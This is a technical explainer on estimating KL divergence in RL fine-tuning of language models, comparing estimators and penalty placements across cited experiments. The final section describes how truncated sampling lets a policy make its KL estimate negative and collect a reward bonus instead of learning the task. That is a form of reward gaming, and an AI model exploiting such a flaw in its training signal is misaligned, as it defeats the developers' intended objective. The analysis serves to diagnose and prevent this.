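| Estimator | Value if A comes up | Value if B comes up | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 | 0.555 |
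| k2 | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 | 0.124 |
| k3 | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 | 0.195 |

k1 is unbiased because the KL is the average log-ratio. But its standard deviation is nearly three times the true KL, and one of its two possible values is negative, which the KL can never be. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the true KL would take about 830 independent tokens with k1 and about 100 with k3.

The advantage of k3 over k1 is greatest when the two distributions are close. Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions with the same standard deviation and different means. When the true KL was 0.005, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true KL, while that of k3 was 1.42 times. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the true KL would therefore take 40,000 samples with k1 and about 200 with k3. When the true KL was 0.5, the ratios were 2 and 1.7, so the choice of estimator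 made little difference.

### Where k3 comes from

k3 is k1 with a correction that averages zero. Statisticians call such a correction a control variate. It has to be high when k1 is low, so that the two partly cancel, and its average has to be known in advance. The quantity r − 1 meets both requirements. Averaged over tokens from the policy, r is the sum of π × (π_ref/π), which is just the sum of the reference model's probabilities, or 1. (This assumes that the policy gives some probability to every token that the reference model might write.) In the example, 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1.

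Adding any multiple of r − 1 therefore leaves the average of k1 unchanged:

−log r + λ(r − 1)

With λ at 0.739, both tokens in the example give 0.193, so the estimate has no noise. That works only because there are two tokens, and finding the right λ requires knowing both distributions in full. Schulman chose λ = 1 because the estimate can then never be negative, since the logarithm of r is never larger than r − 1. He concluded that k3 appeared to be "a strictly better estimator", and it became popular. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), InstructGPT used k1, while *DeepSeekMath* used k3 for GRPO.

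"Strictly better" holds for Schulman's two bell-curve examples but not in general. Amini and colleagues prove that the covariance between the log-ratio and r − 1 is minus the sum of the reverse and forward KLs. It follows that k3 is less noisy than k1 only when

Var(r) < 2 · [ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π) ]

In the two-token example, the left side is 0.56 and the right side is 0.83, so k3 has the lower variance. But the left side can grow much faster than the right, because r has no upper limit and the KL divergences contain only its logarithm.

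### The bias in k2

k2 is an approximation. When r is close to 1, the curves for k2 and k3 almost coincide: at r = 1.05, both are about 0.0012. Further away they separate, and the average of k2 is no longer the KL. Yao and colleagues give the exact average, which is half the variance of the log-ratio plus half the square of the KL. For the two tokens, that is 0.154 + 0.019, or 0.172 after rounding, which is 11% too low.

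The error can go in either direction. In Schulman's tests, k2 overestimated the KL by 0.2% when the true value was 0.005 and by 25% when it was 0.5. For normal distributions like those he used, the relative error is half the KL, which is a good reason to apply k2 to single tokens and never to the log-ratio of a whole response. If response log-ratios followed a normal distribution with a mean of 10 nats, the k2 estimate would be 60 nats.

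However, k2 has the smallest spread of the three estimators in the two-token example. When averaged over fewer than about 55 tokens, it is typically closer to the true KL than k3 is. With more tokens, the noise averages out but the bias remains, so k2 is a poor choice for reporting the KL of a large batch. The main reason to use k2 is that its gradient is correct on average when the tokens come from the current policy, even though its value is biased.

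### What a negative estimate means

A negative k1 on one token is normal. It means only that the policy assigns the token a lower probability than the reference model does, as with B. In the example, a fifth of the tokens have a negative k1. The average over a small sample can also be negative, with a probability of 12% for ten tokens and less than 0.1% for a hundred.

The true KL can't be negative, so an average that is further below zero than sampling noise can explain signals an error. An average of −0.010 nats is unremarkable with a standard error of 0.008, but with a standard error of 0.001 it is ten standard errors below zero. Tokens in the same response depend on one another, so it is safer to calculate the standard error from response totals than to treat each token as an independent observation.

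The likely cause is that the tokens were sampled from a different distribution than the one the trainer uses to score them. Suppose the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, which gives tokens A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and generates a batch. An unrealistically large update then changes the policy's probabilities to 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, and the trainer scores the old batch with the new policy. A and B are equally common in the batch, so k1 averages −0.223 and k3 averages 0.339. Both are wrong, since the new policy's KL divergence from the reference is 0.193. The k1 average reveals the error because a KL divergence can't be negative, but the k3 average looks plausible.

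The documentation for PyTorch's *k3_kl_token_estimate*, which computes k3, warns about this. If the tokens come from a distribution other than π, the result is still nonnegative but estimates neither the reverse nor the forward KL. For stale rollouts, the trainer can multiply each token's estimate by the importance ratio, π/π_old. In the example, the weights are 1.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and they bring both averages back to 0.193. Truncated sampling also creates a mismatch, which k3 can hide because it stays nonnegative.

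### When k3 is the noisier choice

If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.0001 and the reference model gives it 0.1, then r is 1,000, k1 is −6.9 and k3 is 1,000 − 1 − 6.9, or about 992.

Suppose all the other tokens have the same ratio, with a total probability of 0.9999 under the policy and 0.9 under the reference model. On each of them, k1 is 0.105 and k3 is 0.005. The true KL is 0.105, so k1 is almost exactly right on these tokens, while k3 is about a twentieth of the true value. On the rare token, which is sampled once in 10,000 times on average, k3 is 992. About nine out of ten batches of 1,000 tokens don't contain the rare token. When it appears once in a batch, the average of k3 jumps to about 1.0, almost ten times the true KL. The standard deviation on a single token is 9.9 for k3 and 0.07 for k1.

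The average of k3 is still correct in principle, but a trainer would have to score far more than 10,000 tokens to see it. With fewer tokens, the estimate is usually too low, with occasional spikes. The spikes also fall on the wrong text, because a large r means that the policy gives a token a much lower probability than the reference model does, and such a token is probably an ordinary word. A token of gibberish is much more probable under the policy than under the reference model. If the two probabilities are 0.1 and 0.0001, k1 is 6.9 and k3 is 5.9. A single ordinary word that the policy now rarely produces can therefore have a k3 value more than 150 times as large as that of a token of gibberish.

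Amini and colleagues observed this kind of failure with a GPT-2 model that wrote film reviews. They fine-tuned it to write positive ones and estimated its KL divergence from the original model, using 512 short prompts and 4,000 responses to each. With one response per prompt, the k1 estimate averaged 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16. The k3 estimate averaged 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54, about 16 times as large. With the best λ, which they estimated from 1,000 of the samples, the standard deviation was 0.16, no better than k1's. The large standard deviation of k3 came from occasional negative reviews, which were unlikely under the fine-tuned model but still likely under the original. They attribute k3's low average to numerical instability in computing r, though missing some of the rarest responses would have the same effect.

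These figures exaggerate the danger for a typical GRPO run, because Amini and colleagues applied k3 to whole responses, so their r is the product of all the token ratios. For 20 tokens with a ratio of 1.5 each, that product is 3,325 and k3 is about 3,316. Applying k3 to each token and adding the results gives 1.9. GRPO adds up per-token values in this way, so it produces extreme values only when some token has an extreme ratio.

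### Summing over the whole vocabulary

Part of the noise in these estimates comes from the luck of which token the sampler draws at each position. The trainer can remove that part by using the probabilities of all the tokens that it might have drawn:

Σ_v π(v | s_t) · [ log π(v | s_t) − log π_ref(v | s_t) ]

Here v runs over the whole vocabulary and s_t is the prompt plus the text before position t. In the two-token example this gives 0.193 whichever token is sampled. The total for a response still varies, because the text before each position is sampled.

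Statisticians call this technique Rao–Blackwellization. Amini and colleagues prove that the resulting estimate is correct on average and that its variance is never higher than that of k1. It also can't be negative, since it is a sum of exact KLs. On the film reviews, it reduced the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11, so one response gives about as precise an estimate as two responses scored with k1.

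They describe the method as needing no additional computational overhead, which is fair as far as running time goes. A language model already computes a score for every token in the vocabulary at every position, and summing over those scores takes little time compared with producing them. Memory is a bigger problem. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) gives 130,000 to 260,000 tokens as the typical vocabulary size of a modern model. With 150,000 tokens and four bytes per number, storing all the scores for one 10,000-token response takes 6 gigabytes per model, and there are two models. Storing only the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens takes 40 kilobytes per model.

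Amini and colleagues also used the full-vocabulary method in training, with the corresponding estimate of the gradient. They rewarded the film-review model for positive sentiment and trained it five times with each method. The k1 runs ended with quite different rewards and KLs, while the full-vocabulary runs consistently reached a high reward at a reasonable KL. They then trained 18 models with each method, at values of β from 0.01 to 0.1, and picked out the models that no other model beat on both reward and KL. The full-vocabulary method produced 76% of these, and 95% of those with a KL below 5 nats. Less noise seems to have made training more reliable, although they tested only one small model with one simple reward.

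Stale rollouts affect this estimate less than the others. The sum uses the current policy's probabilities for the next token, so it doesn't matter which policy sampled that token. But the older policy still generated the preceding text, and an exact correction needs an importance weight for that text.

### Summing over the top tokens

Zhang and Ba use less memory with a top-k estimate, which computes exact terms for only the most probable tokens. Unlike top-k sampling, it doesn't restrict which tokens the sampler can draw. At each position, the trainer adds up the terms in the sum above for the k tokens that are most probable under the policy. It then draws one extra token from the rest of the vocabulary, multiplies that token's log-ratio by the total probability of the tokens outside the top k, and adds the result.

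In the soup example, the policy gave "hot", "cold", the end-of-text token and "purple" probabilities of 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10, with log-ratios of 0.22, −0.47, 0 and 0.69. With k = 2, the exact part covers "hot" and "cold" and comes to −0.006. The other two tokens have a total probability of 0.25. The extra draw is the end-of-text token 60% of the time, which adds nothing, and "purple" 40% of the time, which adds 0.25 × 0.69, or 0.173. The estimate is therefore either −0.006 or 0.167, so a single estimate can be slightly negative. The estimate averages 0.063, the true KL, and its standard deviation is 0.085, compared with 0.35 for k1.

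Zhang and Ba prove that the estimator is unbiased for any k and that its variance never exceeds that of k1. Setting k to zero gives k1, and setting it to the vocabulary size gives the full sum. With their usual choice of k = 32, the probabilities for a 10,000-token response take up about 1.3 megabytes per model.

They tested the method by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search engine. The reference model was a slowly updated average of the policy's weights, called an exponential moving average (EMA). Average accuracy on seven sets of questions was 34.8% with k3, 36.4% with the top-k estimate of the reverse KL, and 42.3% with a top-k estimate of the forward KL.

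It is hard to tell how much of this improvement comes from less noise. Estimating the reverse KL more precisely added only 1.6 points. The forward version is arguably the fairer comparison, since k3 as a loss term also pushes the policy along the gradient of the forward KL, but Zhang and Ba used half the learning rate for the forward run. The reverse version caught up, at 42.5%, once they added a term that moves probability from the top tokens to the rest. That gain seems to come more from keeping the policy's choices varied than from measuring the KL accurately. The scores also measure whether answers are correct, which is weak evidence of how the text reads.

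Dropping the extra draw and keeping only the top 32 tokens made almost no difference to the forward version, which scored 42.2%. In simulations with a vocabulary of 32,000, Zhang and Ba found that omitting the draw makes the gradient more accurate for small batches, because the draw adds noise, but less accurate for large ones, because the missing tokens cause a bias that doesn't average out. The extra draw is worth keeping for a KL value that developers log over thousands of tokens. Without it, the estimate in the soup example would be −0.006 nats every time.

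## Putting the estimate in the reward or in the loss

An estimator can give the right KL on average and still push the policy in the wrong direction, because training uses the gradient of the penalty. The best-known case is the k3 term in GRPO. Its value is correct on average for freshly sampled text, but differentiating it gives the gradient of the forward KL.

Developers can put the estimate in the reward or in the loss. If it goes in the reward, the trainer computes a number from the sampled text, subtracts β times that number from the score and treats the result as a constant. InstructGPT's developers did this with k1. If it goes in the loss, which is the quantity being minimized, the trainer differentiates the estimator's formula directly. *DeepSeekMath* did this with k3.

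### The two parts of the gradient

Write K(y) for the estimate from a response y, and ∇ for the derivative with respect to the model's weights. The average estimate is the sum of π(y) · K(y) over all responses. A change in the weights changes both factors, so the product rule gives two sums, one of π · ∇K and one of K · ∇π. Since ∇π equals π · ∇log π, both are averages over the policy's own text:

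∇E[K] = E[∇K] + E[K · ∇log π]

E[∇K] comes from the change in the formula's value on text the policy has already written, and E[K · ∇log π] from the change in which texts the policy writes.

An estimate in the loss gives only E[∇K], because automatic differentiation can't differentiate through the random sampling that produced the text. An estimate in the reward gives only E[K · ∇log π], because the trainer treats the reward as a constant. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, warn that several popular open-source projects may use E[∇K] as if it were the full gradient.

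The harm depends on what the missing part contributes. ∇log π always averages zero over tokens sampled from the policy, because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are.

Take the two-token vocabulary again, with probabilities of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B under the policy and 0.5 each under the reference model. Suppose a single weight sets the gap between the two logits. Raising it slightly increases log π(A) at a rate of 0.2 and decreases log π(B) at a rate of 0.8. The true gradient of the reverse KL is 0.222. It is positive, so the trainer lowers the weight and brings A back towards 0.5. The placements give these gradients:

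| Estimator and placement | Gradient if A comes up | Gradient if B comes up | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 0.094 | 0.733 | 0.222 |
| k1 in the loss | 0.200 | −0.800 | 0 |
| k2 in the loss | 0.094 | 0.733 | 0.222 |
| k3 in the loss | 0.075 | 1.200 | 0.300 |
| k3 in the reward | 0.019 | −0.467 | −0.078 |

The derivative of k1 is ∇log π, since the reference model doesn't change. This averages to zero, so putting k1 in the loss adds noise without holding the policy near the reference model. In the reward, k1 gives the entire KL gradient.

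The derivative of k2 is the log-ratio times ∇log π. For a single token, k1 in the reward gives the same term, so k2 has the correct gradient even though its value is biased. The open training library verl has an option that combines the advantages of k2 and k3. According to Yao and colleagues, the code reports the value of k3 but differentiates k2.

For k3, the derivative is (1 − r) · ∇log π, with r = π_ref/π as before. The ∇log π term averages to zero, leaving −r · ∇log π. Averaging that over the policy's tokens is the same as averaging −∇log π over the reference model's tokens, which gives the gradient of the forward KL, 0.300 in the example. This gradient comes entirely from the r − 1 term that Schulman added to reduce noise. Multiplying that term by a number λ leaves the average value of the estimate unchanged but multiplies the average gradient by λ, so at λ = 0 the restraint disappears.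 Tang and Munos therefore call the regularization in GRPO incidental and consider it a bug.

With k3 in the reward, the average is the gradient of the reverse KL minus the gradient of the forward KL. When the policy is close to the reference model, the two nearly cancel. Further from the reference model, the result can have the wrong sign. It does here, so the "penalty" makes A even more likely. Putting k3 in both places restores the correct 0.222.

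### One rare word and one garbled token

The differences grow when the policy and the reference model give a token very different probabilities. Suppose the policy gives an ordinary word a probability of 0.0001 and the reference model gives it 0.1, so r is 1,000. Suppose also that these probabilities are reversed for a garbled token. The weight of a sampled token is the number that multiplies its ∇log π in the gradient of the penalty. A token becomes less likely if its weight is positive and more likely if it is negative.

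| Estimator and placement | Weight on the ordinary word | Weight on the garbled token |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | −6.9 | 6.9 |
| k1 in the loss | 1 | 1 |
| k2 in the loss | −6.9 | 6.9 |
| k3 in the loss | −999 | 0.999 |
| k3 in the reward | 992 | 5.9 |

k3 in the reward is the worst of these. It heavily penalizes an ordinary word for being rare, so training makes the word rarer still, which raises its penalty the next time the policy samples it. Nothing limits this process, because the forward KL, which enters with a minus sign, has no upper bound.

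k3 in the loss does push the ordinary word back up, but with a weight 145 times that of k2. The policy samples this word only once in 10,000 tokens on average, so training proceeds with almost no correction and then receives a very large one. The weight on the garbled token, meanwhile, can never exceed 1, however improbable the reference model finds it.

A forward-KL penalty is therefore a weak guard against gibberish. Suppose the reference model almost always writes fluent answers with a reward of 2, while a gibberish string has a reward of 10 and a log-probability of −300 nats under the reference model. A policy that writes the gibberish a fraction g of the time and otherwise copies the reference model has a forward KL of log[1/(1 − g)], which doesn't depend on the −300 nats. At β = 0.04, the best g is 1 − 0.04/8, or 99.5%. The policy then gains almost 8 points of reward for a penalty of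 0.21. With a reverse-KL penalty at the same β, the ideal policy would be e^100 times less likely to write the gibberish than a fluent answer.

This calculation treats the whole response as a single choice. GRPO instead applies the forward-KL gradient at every position of text the policy has written, and Tang and Munos note that the result is not the gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses. The penalty therefore grows with the length of the gibberish, which gives some protection. But it still depends on how much probability the policy leaves for ordinary words, not on how strange the text that replaces them is.

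Tang and Munos confirmed the difference in a simulation with 100 possible outputs and random rewards. Training with k3 in the loss moved the policy to the forward-KL optimum instead of the intended one. When they removed the reward and trained only to reduce the KL, k3 in the loss reduced it more slowly than the correct gradient did, and with k1 in the loss, the KL rose.

### Token-level and sequence-level KL

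Papers disagree about which placements are "unbiased" partly because they use "KL" for different quantities. The sequence-level KL compares the distributions over whole responses. A token-level penalty differentiates the next-token KL at each position and treats the preceding text as fixed. The sum of the next-token KLs equals the sequence-level KL on average, but the sum of their gradients omits each token's effect on the text that follows.

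Suppose a response starts harmlessly and then becomes garbled, and its four tokens have log-ratios of 0.1, 0, 4 and 5. With k2 in the loss, each token's weight is its own log-ratio, so the opening is hardly discouraged. In the sequence-level gradient, each token's weight is the sum of its own log-ratio and all later ones, so the weights are 9.1, 9, 9 and 5. Earlier log-ratios drop out because a token can't change what came before it.

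Putting k2 in the loss gives the correct gradient for the token-level KL but only part of the gradient for the sequence-level KL. Putting k1 in the reward gives the correct gradient for the sequence-level KL if the trainer credits each token with later penalties as well as its own. Tang and Munos, Shah and colleagues, and Yao and colleagues take the sequence-level KL as the target. Zhang and Ba classify estimators by their token-level gradients and argue that the token-level KL is the better penalty for reasoning models.

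They point out that a sequence-level penalty penalizes each token for the divergence of all the tokens after it, which they say doesn't help when the reasoning is long and the rewards are reliable. Noise is one possible reason. In a response of 10,000 tokens whose log-ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats, the sum that forms the first token's weight has a standard deviation of 10 nats. At β = 0.05, that is 0.5 points of reward, or half the reward for a correct answer, compared with 0.005 points for the token-level weight.

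As evidence, Zhang and Ba compare GRPO with WARP, an earlier method with a sequence-level penalty and a moving-average reference model. In their search-engine experiment, GRPO's accuracy averaged 31.2% and WARP's 10.6%. But the two methods differ in more than the KL term, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from it.

Tang and Munos found the opposite when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimizing the KL between them. With a token-level loss, k3 made little progress, while the correct gradient steadily reduced the KL. The sequence-level gradient reduced it faster. Dropping the log-ratios of earlier tokens cut the noise and helped further, as did subtracting the average log-ratio of the other responses in the batch. The choice of gradient mattered much more here than it would under a light penalty, because the KL was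 the whole objective and the two models started far apart.

Applying k3 to whole responses is much riskier than applying it to tokens. In *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, Ou, Han and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens over several passes instead of writing from left to right. These models have no convenient next-token probabilities, so the KL term has to use an approximate log-probability of the whole response. On Sudoku puzzles, training with k2 was stable and reached the highest reward. With k1 the reward fluctuated and then fell to zero, and with k3 it stayed low. Although k2 badly overstates the KL of a whole response, its gradient remains usable. A response that is 10 nats less likely under the policy than under the reference model has a weight of −10 in the gradient of k2 and about −22,000 in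 the gradient of k3.

### What happened in training

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training questions of MATH, a collection of competition problems. They tried k1 and k3 in the reward and in the loss, with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. They sampled five responses of up to 1,024 tokens to each question from the policy at temperature 1, and used fresh rollouts for every update. They assigned credit with RLOO, which subtracts from each response's reward the average reward of the other responses to the same question.

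With k3 in the reward, accuracy collapsed partly or completely for both models at every β. Shah and colleagues suggest that high bias and variance caused this. The two-token example suggests a more specific cause, the reversed sign.

With k1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen was more robust, training stably at 0.05 but not at 1. Where training was stable, the results resembled those without a KL penalty, as expected if the gradient averages zero. The instability shows that noise can disrupt training even when it averages zero, and a larger β amplifies that noise.

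The other two placements, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss, were stable throughout, and both gave higher accuracy at lower β. After 250 steps at β = 0.05, k1 in the reward gave higher accuracy than k3 in the loss. For Qwen, the relative improvement was 6.2% on two sets of mathematics problems and 19.1% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were not part of the training. For Llama, the improvement was larger in mathematics (15.9%) than in the sciences (3.7%). The correct gradient helped in both cases, but it is hard to conclude from these results that it is especially good for generalization.

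A further test at β = 0.1 supports the idea that getting the gradient right matters more than which estimator is used. Putting either k1 or k3 in both the reward and the loss gives the correct average gradient, and both combinations beat k3 in the loss alone. The best results on mathematics came from k1 in the reward, and the best on the science questions came from k3 in both places.

But the same β can restrain the policy more with one placement than with the other. If k3 in the loss holds the policy back more at β = 0.05, it could score lower for that reason alone, since a weaker penalty gave higher accuracy with both placements. Tang and Munos avoided this problem by plotting reward against the KL the policy actually reached. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same MATH questions, and at β = 0.001 k3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave similar curves. They attribute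 this to the policy staying close to the reference model, where the forward and reverse KLs almost coincide. The advantage that Shah and colleagues measured may therefore come partly from the strength of the penalty. They also measured the entropy and the forward KL of the two kinds of policy, and say that neither explains the difference in accuracy.

### KL in the reward with GRPO

Yao and colleagues also put k1 in the reward, and their training collapsed on all three models they tried, which ranged from 1.7 to 30 billion parameters. The results probably differ because of how the trainers compute advantages from rewards. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and RLOO doesn't.

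Suppose all five responses in a group are correct, and the log-ratios summed over each response are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 nats. With the penalty in the loss, GRPO gives them no credit, because their rewards are equal. With the penalty in the reward, the rewards differ slightly, and dividing by their standard deviation turns those differences into credits of 1.41, 0.71, 0, −0.71 and −1.41. The division cancels β, so a penalty meant to be a hundredth of the reward has as much influence as the difference between right and wrong answers would have in another group.

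Yao and colleagues argue more generally that, for rewards of 0 or 1, GRPO follows the gradient of 2 · arcsin(√p) rather than the gradient of p, where p is the chance of a correct answer. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards therefore rescales the reward by a factor that depends on the question, and it also rescales any KL penalty included in the reward.

Their solution, FRPO (Future-KL Regularized Policy Optimization), computes GRPO's credit from the original reward and then subtracts β times the sum of the current and later log-ratios from each token's credit. Training didn't collapse with responses of up to 8,192 tokens and β at 0.01, so the noise in long sums doesn't necessarily cause collapse.

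The gains in accuracy depended on the model. On the 30-billion-parameter model, FRPO had higher average accuracy than k3 in the loss on all six sets of mathematics problems, including 24.2% against 10.2% on AIME 2025. On the 4-billion-parameter model, its average accuracy was lower on all six. These results are a reason not to put the penalty in the reward before GRPO's division, but they don't establish whether the sequence-level penalty is better than the token-level one.

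### Stale rollouts and DeepSeek's correction

All the gradients so far are for rollouts from the current policy. In the earlier example of a stale batch, A and B are equally common, although the policy now gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The average gradient of k3 in the loss is then 0.64, more than twice the forward-KL gradient that it gives on fresh text. With k1 in the loss, the average is −0.30 instead of zero, so the trainer makes A even more likely. In general, k1 in the loss lowers the probability of the tokens in the batch, and on stale text this drives the current policy away from the policy that generated it. Shah and colleagues observed worse instability with k1 in the loss when they took several steps on each batch.

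They also ran asynchronous training, in which generation continues while the trainer updates the weights, so the rollouts are always somewhat out of date. They used Dr. GRPO, a GRPO variant that does not divide by the standard deviation. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, with β at 0.005 and asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20. Training remained stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, but not with k1 in the loss, k3 in the reward or no penalty. A run with Qwen2.5-7B on MATH at level 10 showed the same pattern, and k1 in the reward again scored higher than k3 in the loss on every test. None of these placements gives a correct gradient on out-of-date rollouts, so a penalty can evidently stabilize training without one.

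Another advantage of putting the estimate in the reward is that it gets the same correction for staleness as the rest of the reward, because it becomes part of the credit that PPO and GRPO multiply by the importance ratio, π/π_old. GRPO's original objective leaves the KL term outside that product, so it isn't corrected. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) identified this omission and proposed multiplying k3 by π/π_old. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the technical report on a large open model, adopts the same correction.

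The multiplication also changes the direction of the KL, which is easy to miss. Written out, the corrected term is

(π/π_old) · k3 = [ π_ref − π + π · log(π/π_ref) ] / π_old

Differentiating the bracket with respect to π gives −1 + log(π/π_ref) + 1, and the ones cancel. The gradient is therefore

(π/π_old) · log(π/π_ref) · ∇log π

On fresh rollouts π/π_old is 1, and this is the gradient of k2, which is correct for the token-level reverse KL. The ordinary word with r = 1,000 has a weight of −6.9 instead of −999. If its probability had fallen from 0.001 to 0.0001 since the policy generated the batch, the weight would be −0.69, while the uncorrected weight would still be −999. On the stale batch of As and Bs, the corrected average is 0.222, as it should be.

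This works only if the trainer differentiates through the ratio π/π_old. If the code treats the ratio as a constant, the ratio corrects for staleness but leaves the forward-KL gradient in place, and the word in a fresh batch still has a weight of −999. Zhang and Ba therefore handle the gradient and the staleness separately. They multiply k3 by π divided by a frozen copy of itself, a factor that equals 1 but has a gradient, and then apply a constant importance weight if the rollouts are stale. Both methods correct only for the current token. Correcting for the preceding text as well would mean multiplying the ratios of all its tokens, which is very noisy for long responses.

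*DeepSeek-V3.2* justifies the change on the grounds that the gradient of k3 gives a token a disproportionate weight, with no upper limit, when the policy has made it much rarer than it is under the reference model. According to the report, the resulting noise accumulates over updates until it lowers the quality of the samples and makes training unstable. The explanation fits the algebra, but the report gives no figures for sample quality with and without the correction. Training also used top-p sampling with a stored mask of the allowed tokens, so we can't isolate the effect of the KL estimate from the final model's quality.

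Zhang and colleagues do report results, but for a complete training method. With Qwen3-4B, their method reached 52% on AIME 2025, compared with 41% for GRPO at its best. The method also changes the clipping and periodically replaces the reference model, so the importance weight is only one possible cause of the improvement. The reverse KL was not always better than the forward KL. In one version of the method, a properly weighted forward KL reached 62% on AIME 2024, compared with 53% for the reverse KL. For mathematics problems, the direction of the penalty may matter less than whether the gradient matches the chosen objective.

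### Choosing a placement

Almost all of this evidence concerns accuracy, reward or the KL itself. Shah and colleagues, Yao and colleagues, Zhang and Ba, and Zhang and colleagues counted correct answers. Ou and colleagues tracked reward on Sudoku, and Tang and Munos measured reward and divergence. None of them had readers judge the text or counted garbled responses. The only direct claim about the text is the remark about sample quality in *DeepSeek-V3.2*. The case that the reverse KL keeps text readable therefore rests on the algebra, while the case against k1 in the loss and k3 in the reward rests on both the algebra and failed training runs.

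| Placement | Average gradient on fresh rollouts | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Sequence-level reverse KL | The default with PPO or RLOO |
| k1 subtracted after GRPO's normalization | Sequence-level reverse KL, if the sum includes later tokens | With GRPO, when early tokens should share the penalty for what follows |
| k2 in the loss | Token-level reverse KL | With fresh rollouts, when sequence-level sums are too noisy |
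| k3 times π/π_old in the loss | Token-level reverse KL | With GRPO and several steps per batch, differentiating through the ratio |
| k3 in the loss | Token-level forward KL | To reproduce older GRPO recipes, while the policy stays close to the reference model |
| k3 in both the reward and the loss | Sequence-level reverse KL | Correct, but more complicated than k1 in the reward |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Never |
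| k3 in the reward | Reverse KL minus forward KL at each token, plus the effect on later tokens | Never |

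## How truncated sampling can make the KL estimate negative

When rollouts come from a truncated sampler, the KL estimate can become negative. The trainer subtracts this estimate from the score, so a negative value raises the reward. Hugging Face describes this problem in the guide to TRL, its open training library. The guide says that exploiting such a flaw in generation is often much easier than learning the task, and that the negative term can become so large that the score hardly matters.

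With top-k sampling, for example, the policy can spread its probability more evenly over the vocabulary. The top tokens then become less probable than under the reference model, but the sampler still picks them, so their log-ratios are negative.

### What practitioners have reported

The evidence for the exploit consists of practitioners' reports. TRL's developers saw negative KL twice in the library's early days, and both times the generation function caused it. The library later gained a warning that a negative KL "might be a precursor for failed training" and that wrong generation settings sometimes cause it.

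A user training a small Gemma model with PPO posted that warning in *Unstable PPO training*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum. The reward came from a model that judged whether a text answered a question. The logged KL was −5,529.82, and TRL skipped a batch because the average importance ratio, π/π_old, was about 2.4 × 10^15, against a limit of 10. The run ended with probabilities that were no longer valid numbers, and a lower learning rate only delayed the failure. The negative KL was clearly more than sampling noise. But an average ratio that large means that at least one token's log-probability rose by at least 35 nats between generation and update, so the weights may simply have diverged. The post doesn't give any top-k or top-p setting, but one remedy the user tried was a minimum length, which can itself make the estimate negative.

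Hugging Face suggests another contributing cause in its reproduction of OpenAI's 2019 code. PyTorch's version of Adam, the standard optimizer, makes larger updates early in training than the TensorFlow version that OpenAI used. After two epochs, the approximate KL between the old and new policies was six times as large with PyTorch's version. A large KL penalty might then dominate the reward, so that training mainly reduces the penalty and pushes it below zero. This could explain why training would focus on the penalty, but not how the average KL estimate becomes negative. With full sampling and fresh rollouts, minimizing the penalty makes the policy a copy of the reference model, with a KL of zero.

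The algebra is much more certain than the exploit, which no controlled experiment seems to have reproduced. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (Wang, Steeves and Liu, 2026) compares truncated and full sampling in otherwise identical runs. Those runs had no KL term, so the results show how truncation changes the policy but not whether a policy learns to collect the bonus. Hugging Face says that it usually has no trouble after turning off top-k, top-p and the minimum length, an informal observation that fits the explanation.

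### Why the average falls below zero

Let S be the set of tokens that the sampler keeps at some position, and π(S) their total probability under the policy. The sampler divides the probability of each kept token by π(S), so for those tokens log π = log μ + log π(S). The average log-ratio of the sampled tokens is therefore

E_μ[ log π − log π_ref ] = KL(μ ‖ π_ref) + log π(S)

The KL term is at least zero, and log π(S) is at most zero. The average is negative when the policy puts enough probability outside S to make log π(S) larger in magnitude than the KL term.

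Take a vocabulary of four tokens and a sampler that keeps the top two:

| Token | Reference model | Policy | Top-2 sampler | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.67 | −0.31 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.33 | −0.31 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0 | 1.22 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0 | 1.22 |

Here π(S) is 0.66, and its logarithm is −0.42. KL(μ ‖ π_ref) is 0.11, so the average is −0.31 nats. The true KL of the policy is

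0.66 × (−0.31) + 0.34 × 1.22 ≈ 0.21 nats

The positive part comes entirely from C and D, which the sampler never draws.

If every position in a 200-token response looked like this, the estimate would be −62 nats. At β = 0.1, the policy would receive a bonus of 6.2 points instead of the correct penalty of 4.2. With rewards scaled to a standard deviation of 1, as in Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, few real improvements would raise the reward that much. At the default settings in Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, which uses k1 in the reward, a β of 0.05 and responses of 53 tokens, the bonus would still be 0.8 points.

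Nothing in the rollouts would look wrong. The policy still gives A twice the probability of B, as the reference model does, so a top-2 sampler picks A and B at the same rates from either model, and the scores don't change. But the probability of the tail, C and D, has grown from 10% to 34%. With full sampling, about 68 of every 200 tokens would come from the tail, compared with 20 for the reference model.

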